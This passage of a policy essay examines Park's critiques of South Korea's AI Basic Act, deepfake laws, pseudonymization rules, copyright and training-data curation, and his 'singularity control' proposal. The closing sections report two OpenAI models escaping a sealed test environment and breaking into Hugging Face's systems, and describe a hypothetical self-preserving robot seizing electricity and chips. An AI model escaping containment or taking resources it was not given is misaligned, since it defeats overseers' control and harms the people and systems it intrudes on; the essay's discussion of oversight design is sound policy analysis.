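South Korean rights groups make nearly the opposite complaint. Park's chapter cites an article by Oh Byung-il of the digital rights group Jinbonet for the criticism that the Act bans no AI practices, sets inadequate fines and offers no remedy to people harmed by AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) shows that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, has a tier of prohibited systems above its high-risk tier. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the Korean Act's maximum fine is 0.003% of one year's revenue.

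Industry groups wanted the duties delayed, and the grace period gave them much of what they asked for. Digital Today called it a de facto deferral of regulation. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF also asked for changes to the text. It criticized broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers", and proposed limiting the Act to systems that create new problems for regulators.

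Park agrees with ITIF that the law should not burden software merely because it is AI, but his reason is freedom of expression, while ITIF is mainly concerned with innovation and competition. He could therefore also agree with the rights groups on remedies. A person wrongly denied a loan by a faulty system has suffered the kind of external harm that Park's test requires, and a right to compensation would address that harm more directly than many of the Act's plans and records do. Park reports in the chapter that the Act lacks this remedy, but he does not discuss whether it should be added.

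### The election deepfake ban

Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, enacted in December 2023, bans campaign deepfakes from 90 days before an election until election day. It covers "virtual" sounds, images and videos that are made with AI and difficult to distinguish from reality. Anyone who makes, edits or shares one to campaign faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. The ban applies even if the content is true, the person shown agreed to it and the video is labeled. Outside the 90 days, campaign deepfakes are allowed if they are labeled.

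Park gives the example of a candidate's profile photo that AI has retouched to make the candidate look younger or more passionate. He says this is a crime if the retouching is good enough to go unnoticed. He also objects that the law has no exception for satire, parody or hyperbole, unlike similar state laws in the United States. But a court could decide that a lightly retouched photograph is not a "virtual" image, and an obvious caricature is easy to distinguish from reality. The ban does threaten realistic satire. In May 2025 the election commission filed a complaint against three YouTube channel operators over deepfakes that showed presidential candidates in prison uniforms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. Some viewers might take such a picture for news, while others might see it as a comment on the candidates'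 legal troubles.

The history of the law helps Park's case. During the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's party used an AI avatar of him to answer voters' questions, and some of its local candidates then used the avatar to fake his endorsement. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), the lawmakers who took up the problem in 2023 at first leaned toward allowing AI content with clear labels. They moved toward a ban after one member argued that fake videos were hard to define and easy to abuse. The lawmakers had thus considered a milder rule, and they kept it for the part of the year that the ban does not cover.

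The best defense of the ban is that a convincing fake released two days before the vote can mislead people before anyone proves it false. That supports a ban on deceptive videos in the last days of a campaign much better than it supports a 90-day ban that includes labeled and truthful ones.

Officials have mostly enforced the law by asking for posts to be deleted. By May 20, 2026, two weeks before the local elections, the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake posts. It had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and asked for one investigation. An official told the newspaper that people often complain about interference with posts they made simply as fans. The legal newspaper 한국법률일보 reported that before the 2025 presidential election, the commission warned that voters could face punishment even for posting a deepfake in support of a favorite candidate.

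Open Net filed a constitutional complaint against the 90-day ban on October 1, 2025. In its statement on the case, it argues that the ban covers reconstructions of real events for which no footage survives, as well as voters who use a virtual persona to conceal their identity because they fear retaliation. It also says that the existing crime of publishing false facts about candidates is enough to address harmful deepfakes.

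A recent conviction supports that last point. In December 2026, Lee Bo-ram reported in the newspaper Segye Ilbo that an Ulsan court had fined a would-be candidate 2 million won over a video falsely presenting him as TIME magazine's cover subject. He had posted it in February, before the 90-day period began, and the case involved a separate provision that increases the punishment for spreading falsehoods with deepfakes. Prosecutors could therefore pursue a deceptive video without relying on the blanket ban.

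The complaint still appears to be pending. On November 26, 2026, the Constitutional Court struck down an older election rule that banned distributing documents that could influence a vote during the 180 days before it. Jang Hye-jin, also in Segye Ilbo, reported that the court found the restriction excessive, the same ground Open Net invokes. The ruling is encouraging for Open Net but does not decide its case, since a leaflet does not pose the same risk of deception as a faked recording.

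### The sexual deepfake law

The other law, Article 14-2 of the Sexual Crimes Special Punishment Act, punishes anyone who edits or fabricates images, video or audio of a person against their will in a form that may cause sexual desire or shame. Making or distributing such material carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Distributing it online for profit carries at least three years. Since October 2024, possessing, buying, storing or viewing it has carried up to three years or a fine of 30 million won.

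Park said in Nashville that the law "rightly bans" sexual deepfakes made without consent, but he objects to its breadth. Under defamation law, an image that nobody could believe is not a crime, but this law has no such limit and no exception for satire. He suggests that it could ban a virtual version of the well-known nude figurine of Donald Trump. The law also does not require the image to mislead anyone. In the chapter, he says that a truthful picture of a sexual situation would still be a crime if someone had changed only the color of the sky. He also worries about how broadly courts might interpret "sexual desire or shame", because a court applied the same words in a related offense to a man who had secretly filmed a woman in leggings.

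Most of the people the law protects have not been politicians. In 2024, cases came to light at Seoul National University, at Inha University and among schoolchildren. A December 2025 report by the Gyeonggi women and family foundation found that victims and offenders were concentrated in their teens and twenties. A student whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her suffers even if they all know it is fake, because she has lost control over how others see her body. A label saying "made with AI" would not restore that control.

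Requiring falsity would therefore miss much of the harm. Park's own harm test doesn't require it, because the test depends on whether speech injures someone, and a picture can do so without deceiving anybody. His example of the sky has the same weakness. The law applies only if the editing or distribution is against the person's will, and sharing a real sexual picture without consent is harmful regardless of the sky's color.

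His point about satire is stronger. A crude nude caricature of a president can be political criticism, and a prison sentence of up to seven years is a serious threat to the artist. An exception would need careful limits, though, or people could pass off sexual images of any female politician as satire.

The hardest question is whether to punish possession. Park accepts that a state may punish people for possessing images of child sexual abuse, because demand for them leads to the abuse of real children. He argues that this reasoning fails for deepfakes of adults, since making one involves no sexual crime against the person shown, and the harm begins only when someone shares the image with a third party. This is a good argument against punishing someone who makes an image and never shows it to anyone, but it is much weaker for someone who views deepfakes in a chat group, because that viewer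 is the third party. Buyers also give other people a reason to make more. A narrower offense could cover people who buy such images or knowingly obtain them from others, but not those who make one and keep it private.

Park also relies on a 2002 US Supreme Court ruling that protected sexual images of children made without involving a real child. South Korea's Constitutional Court seems less receptive to this argument. In June 2026 it upheld a five-year minimum sentence for distributing virtual images of child sexual exploitation for profit, as Park Sang-hyuk (2026) reported for the news site Pressian. That case concerned selling images, so the court could still treat private possession differently.

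## Training data, privacy and the AI rules Park proposes

Park wants some regulation of AI. He criticizes the AI Basic Act and its European model for regulating what people use AI for while neglecting the data that developers train it on. Most of his proposals therefore concern data. The exception is a plan to control experiments that might produce a machine that tries to preserve itself.

### One patient's health record

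In his chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Park gives the example of a hospital that wants to train a model to answer questions about the usual treatment for a disease. The records are years old, and asking every former patient for consent would be expensive and nearly impossible. Instead, the hospital pseudonymizes the records by replacing names and other identifying details with codes and storing the key that links codes to people separately. Article 28-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's data protection law, then lets it use the coded records without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest.

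Now a former patient asks what data the researchers hold about her, or asks them to leave her out. The hospital can find her record only by using the key. That would be re-identification, which Article 28-5 bans without exception, so the hospital refuses. Civic groups had demanded the ban to protect people like her, because the law gave organizations so much freedom with coded data. In Open Net's *Data governance for open data* (2025), Park describes the same dilemma for customers who want an insurer to remove them from its data pool.

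Article 28-7 is a second obstacle. As written in February 2020, it removed people's rights to see their data, correct it or stop its use once an organization had pseudonymized it for any purpose. Open Net warned in *PIPA’s misguided derogation on pseudonymized data puts privacy at risk* (2020) that a telecom company could pseudonymize its whole customer database, leave the key with a third party and refuse every request. The legislature later limited Article 28-7 to data pseudonymized for research, statistics or archiving, as Open Net had asked. This restored the telecom customer's rights on paper, but not those of the patient whose record the hospital pseudonymized for research.

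### The Supreme Court's 2025 judgment

The patient might still object before the hospital pseudonymizes her record. Five mobile phone customers tried this with their carrier, which Lee (2025) identifies as SK Telecom in *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI*. One of them emailed the company in October 2020 to demand that it stop pseudonymizing his or her data for research, statistics or archiving. The company refused, and the five sued in February 2021. The Seoul High Court ruled for them in December 2023. Open Net (2025) explains in a statement on the case that the lower courts reasoned that Article 28-7 did not apply because the customers were exercising their right over data that still identified them.

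On July 18, 2025, four judges of the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) unanimously reversed that ruling and sent the case back. Article 37 lets people demand a halt to the "processing" of their data, but the judges held that this doesn't cover pseudonymization. They noted that the 2020 amendment defines processing and pseudonymization separately. They also reasoned that pseudonymizing data lowers the risk of identification, whereas processing can endanger privacy, and that the legislature wanted to make more data available for AI and other new technologies.

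The judges' argument from definitions is weaker than it looks, because the definition of pseudonymization they quote describes it as processing personal data so that nobody can recognize the person without extra information. Processing also includes editing, and replacing a name with a code can fairly be called editing. Open Net argues that pseudonymization is partial destruction of data, another listed form of processing. The judges answered that destruction leaves nothing to process further, but they did not address editing separately. The customers wanted to prevent the research that pseudonymization makes possible without their consent, and the judges' point about risk does not address that.

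Park reads the judgment too broadly when he writes that it puts pseudonymization outside data protection law. The judges decided only what a person can stop under Article 37, although other courts could extend their reasoning.

Park proposes counting pseudonymization as processing but letting organizations do it without consent, because a measure that protects privacy falls within the reasonable scope of the purpose they collected the data for. People would keep a reasonable right to object and to see their data. An organization could re-identify a person's record at that person's request.

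The exception to the re-identification ban is easy to defend, since the ban exists to protect the person who is asking. A separate keyholder could look up her code and tell the researchers to delete that row without revealing her name. In 2020, Open Net asked that different parties hold the keys and the records when organizations combine databases, and the government agreed.

The right to object is more contentious. Kim Hyun-kyung (2024), criticizing the High Court's ruling, argued that coding data and then using it for research are parts of one operation, so a right to stop the coding would undermine Article 28-2. If many patients with a stigmatized illness opted out, the remaining records could also misrepresent the disease. Open Net proposes, in a bill it prepared with the lawmaker Min Byung-duk, to follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and refuse requests only where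 they would obstruct the research, which one patient among 100,000 opting out would hardly do.

Once the hospital has trained its model, deleting her row doesn't undo the row's effect on the model. The right to object is therefore most useful before training, and the Supreme Court removed it at the earliest point. Park is also too confident when he writes that AI can learn from health records without retaining them. He concedes in his discussion of copyright that AI output sometimes resembles the original work, and a model that can reproduce a passage from a novel might reproduce one from a medical file.

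South Korean law is moving away from Park's remedy. The Constitutional Court accepted that the pseudonymization rules restrict people's control over their information but upheld them as proportionate. IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* describes how South Korea has made pseudonymization a legal condition for using some data without consent. In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min discusses an AI data amendment for cases where even pseudonymization isn't enough. The amendment relies on the regulator's discretion, subject to safeguards, a public or protective purpose and a markedly low risk of unfair infringement. Park said in September 2025 that Open Net's bill had made no progress in two years. According to Open Net, he has since given a keynote on rights over pseudonymized data to a meeting of Asian privacy scholars. The privacy regulator, the PIPC (2026), consulted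 the public on wider reforms in August 2026.

### Machine reading and copyright

Developers face a similar question of consent when they train on books and articles. Park says copyright law doesn't apply when a person reads a book, and he asks why it should apply when a machine reads one. He argues that if the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* could stop AI from taking facts from their articles, people who get their news through AI would receive inferior knowledge. In a September 2025 talk to Korean lawyers, summarized by Open Net (2025), he relied on the doctrine that copyright protects expression but not ideas, and on the exhaustion doctrine, under which rights holders who have been paid for a copy cannot charge again each time someone enjoys it.

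The first doctrine helps him more than the second. Exhaustion assumes somebody paid for the copy, which is often untrue of text that a developer collects from the web. The comparison with a human reader also leaves out that developers ordinarily copy and store a text to train on it. At the output stage, the comparison can even favor publishers, since a person who reproduces a protected passage may also infringe copyright.

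South Korean officials take a stricter view. In January 2024 the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published guidelines stating that training on protected works "requires the consent of copyright holders". Park objects that they did not explain why, although since 2012 South Korea has had an American-style fair use clause, which permits some unlicensed copying. The two bodies do acknowledge that the law on fair use in training is unclear, and they advise developers to secure a legal basis before training. Park expects South Korea to follow the American courts.

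To support artists, Park prefers a right, which they could not sell or waive, to a small payment each time someone publicly exploits their work. He says Spain and 20 other countries have such a right. It would help authors who sold their copyright cheaply, whereas a rule requiring consent would benefit whoever now owns the copyright. But training takes place inside a company, so a payment for public exploitation might not cover it.

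### Access, diversity and curation

Park describes current AI as a statistical machine that returns the most probable response to a prompt. In an October 2025 talk published by Open Net (2025), he concluded that AI can work for everyone only if everyone's data is in the training set. He suspects, for instance, that Amazon's hiring data included too few successful female executives. He wants more developers to have access to data so they can train AI in different ways. He supports requiring platforms to work with competing services and to let users take their data elsewhere. In his Nashville speech, published by Open Net, he praised Current AI, a project launched in France in 2025 to pool data from several governments for open use.

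Privacy concerns keep court judgments out of AI training sets, under the same data protection law that officials have used against critics, including a whistleblower whom the Supreme Court acquitted in September 2025. Park told his October audience that South Korean police had used a legal AI when they dismissed a child welfare complaint and had cited a case that did not exist. Open access to judgments might not have prevented the error, but it would have made the citation easier to check.

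He also wants bias, hate and falsehood removed from training data. He compares training AI to teaching a child, who learns to recognize a cat from many pictures and whose textbooks adults prepare carefully. In remarks made in Bangkok in 2024 (Open Net, 2024), he preferred this approach to censoring AI's output or requiring human control of high-risk uses. He wanted universities to help vet the data, drawing on Kant, Hegel, Marx and Rawls.

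Making training data diverse can conflict with removing prejudice from it. Data from everyone includes their prejudices, and a crude filter for racist language would also delete the testimony of people who quote the abuse they received. A model may even need examples of hate speech to recognize it.

Park repeatedly cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that he says became racist and sexist because it trained on existing Twitter data and learned that controversy attracts followers. He leaves out the main cause, which is that users deliberately fed Tay abusive messages after its launch in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Cleaner data before the launch would not have stopped those users. Tay is better evidence for controlling how a system responds to users, and what it learns from them, after release.

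Park thinks developers and civic groups should curate training data, and that the government should be completely banned from moderating it. In February 2025 he wanted to leave unfairness in the data to ethical debate rather than regulation. By October he was less sure, saying "Maybe, we need a regulation that forces such sanitization process" without specifying what should be removed.

A law could require a developer to publish its criteria, consult outside groups, record what it removes and test the resulting model. A regulator could check all of this without deciding which texts are hateful. But a developer could complete every step and still remove almost nothing. The regulator would then have to either accept the result, which would make the duty a formality, or reject it and begin to decide what the data should leave out.

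Existing law already defines wrongdoing for some uses of AI. For example, a new law could require developers to test a hiring model against job discrimination rules, which courts interpret. No similar standard exists for falsehood in general, and Park, who testified against the old false-news crime, has good reason not to want one. Within the limits Park sets, a law could at most require disclosure and testing, and leave developers to decide what to delete.

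Even that fits poorly with his objection to AI labels as compelled speech, because making a company edit its training data is a greater intrusion than making it disclose that content is AI-generated. Private curation also conflicts with his hope that the internet would end elite control of mass communication, because a few companies and the civic groups they consult would shape the answers that millions of people receive. His proposals for wider access to data would reduce this danger, since other developers could make different choices.

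### AI sovereignty

Governments can also seek control of training data in the name of "AI sovereignty". Park uses the phrase for a state's claim to control AI and its output for the sake of the nation, which goes beyond building its own models. In a December 2025 talk published by Open Net (2025), he warned that such claims give governments a stronger excuse for data localization, rules that keep data inside the country. He equates localization with a partial internet shutdown because it makes censorship and surveillance easier. It would also make global models less useful to local users by keeping local material out of them.

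His second fear is censorship through the training set. A government could delete all criticism of a monarchy, for example, and the model would never learn it. He says the Chinese model DeepSeek cannot discuss some political events because its training data was censored. He thinks Thailand's government is more heavily involved in sovereign AI than South Korea's, where private companies lead with state support.

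Park mostly warns about what governments could do. He says the Philippines and Indonesia could use sovereign AI as a pretext for data localization, and that India "toyed with" localizing language models in 2022, but he doesn't describe any of the three passing a localization law for this reason. His argument against localization also doesn't apply to national models, since a country can train one at home and still let its data leave. Park accepts that a global model may need further training to suit local conditions.

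One of his examples undercuts the warning. He says a global model trained without Korean material won't give answers favorable to South Korea's position on Dokdo, islands that Japan also claims. A government that wanted AI to repeat its official line could use the same argument. The better reason to include Korean sources is that users could learn what each side claims.

### Singularity control

Park's remaining proposal would involve the state directly. In a text that Open Net (2025) published after the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, he argues that human thought depends on conditions such as a separate body, scarce resources, a limited life and an instinct for self-preservation. He expects a "true singularity" only when somebody puts an AI into those conditions. Park uses the term differently from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author. According to the University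 of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026), Vinge defined the singularity in 1993 as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, too fast for people to predict or control.

Park imagines a robot that runs on a limited battery, can communicate with people and other robots, and is commanded above all to prolong its life. If its makers released it into human society, it might seize the electricity and chips it needed at people's expense. Park thinks that companies have avoided building such a robot because it would escape their control and stop serving their shareholders, but that they may try if other routes to the singularity fail.

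He therefore suggests a review modeled on institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects before it begins. The reviewers would check that the experiment's environment is controlled well enough to stop the AI from going rogue. He doesn't say who would appoint them or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Many research boards belong to the institution whose work they review, and an AI company's own review board would have a conflict of interest.

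Park justifies the proposal by calling AI's existential risks "real and a clear and present danger". In his chapter eight months later, he faulted the AI Basic Act's computing threshold because the government had shown no such danger. He can reconcile the two by saying that a body and a survival command are signs of danger in a way that heavy computation is not. But the thought experiment he uses to support his own proposal, about a machine he says nobody has tried to build, would not meet the standard he sets for the government.

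The review would also cover research, which his chapter says freedom of expression protects. Park has a better answer to this objection, because releasing a robot among people is an action that could harm them. But that justifies reviewing the release better than it justifies reviewing the earlier design work.

Events in 2026 exposed a larger problem with his trigger. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion, according to the University of Sydney. Singularity control would not have applied to the models because they had no body. The intrusion also contradicts Park's statement in Bangkok that "AI produces information not actions", since breaking into a computer system is an action.

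The robot Park fears is dangerous because it would take resources that people had not given it, and software can already do some of that through a network. None of this amounts to an existential catastrophe, and Park could say that his proposal concerns only the worst case.

His picture of AI as a statistical machine has also held up poorly. He said in October 2025 that AI is not intelligent in any sense that an animal or a person is, and that it "regurgitates" probable answers. Three months earlier, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so there were no published answers to regurgitate. In 2026, AI solved major open problems in mathematics. Models may still produce text by predicting what comes next, but that is weak evidence about how well they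 can reason, and these models solved the problems without a body or a limited life.

A better trigger would depend on what a system can do, such as break out of a test environment or copy itself to other computers. The computing threshold that Park criticizes is a rough proxy for such abilities, and it is more likely than his own trigger to cover models like OpenAI's. His proposal has one advantage over the AI Basic Act, because it calls for a review before risky experiments, while the Act may not cover internal tests. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test, and a review could have examined the sealed environment before they got out.
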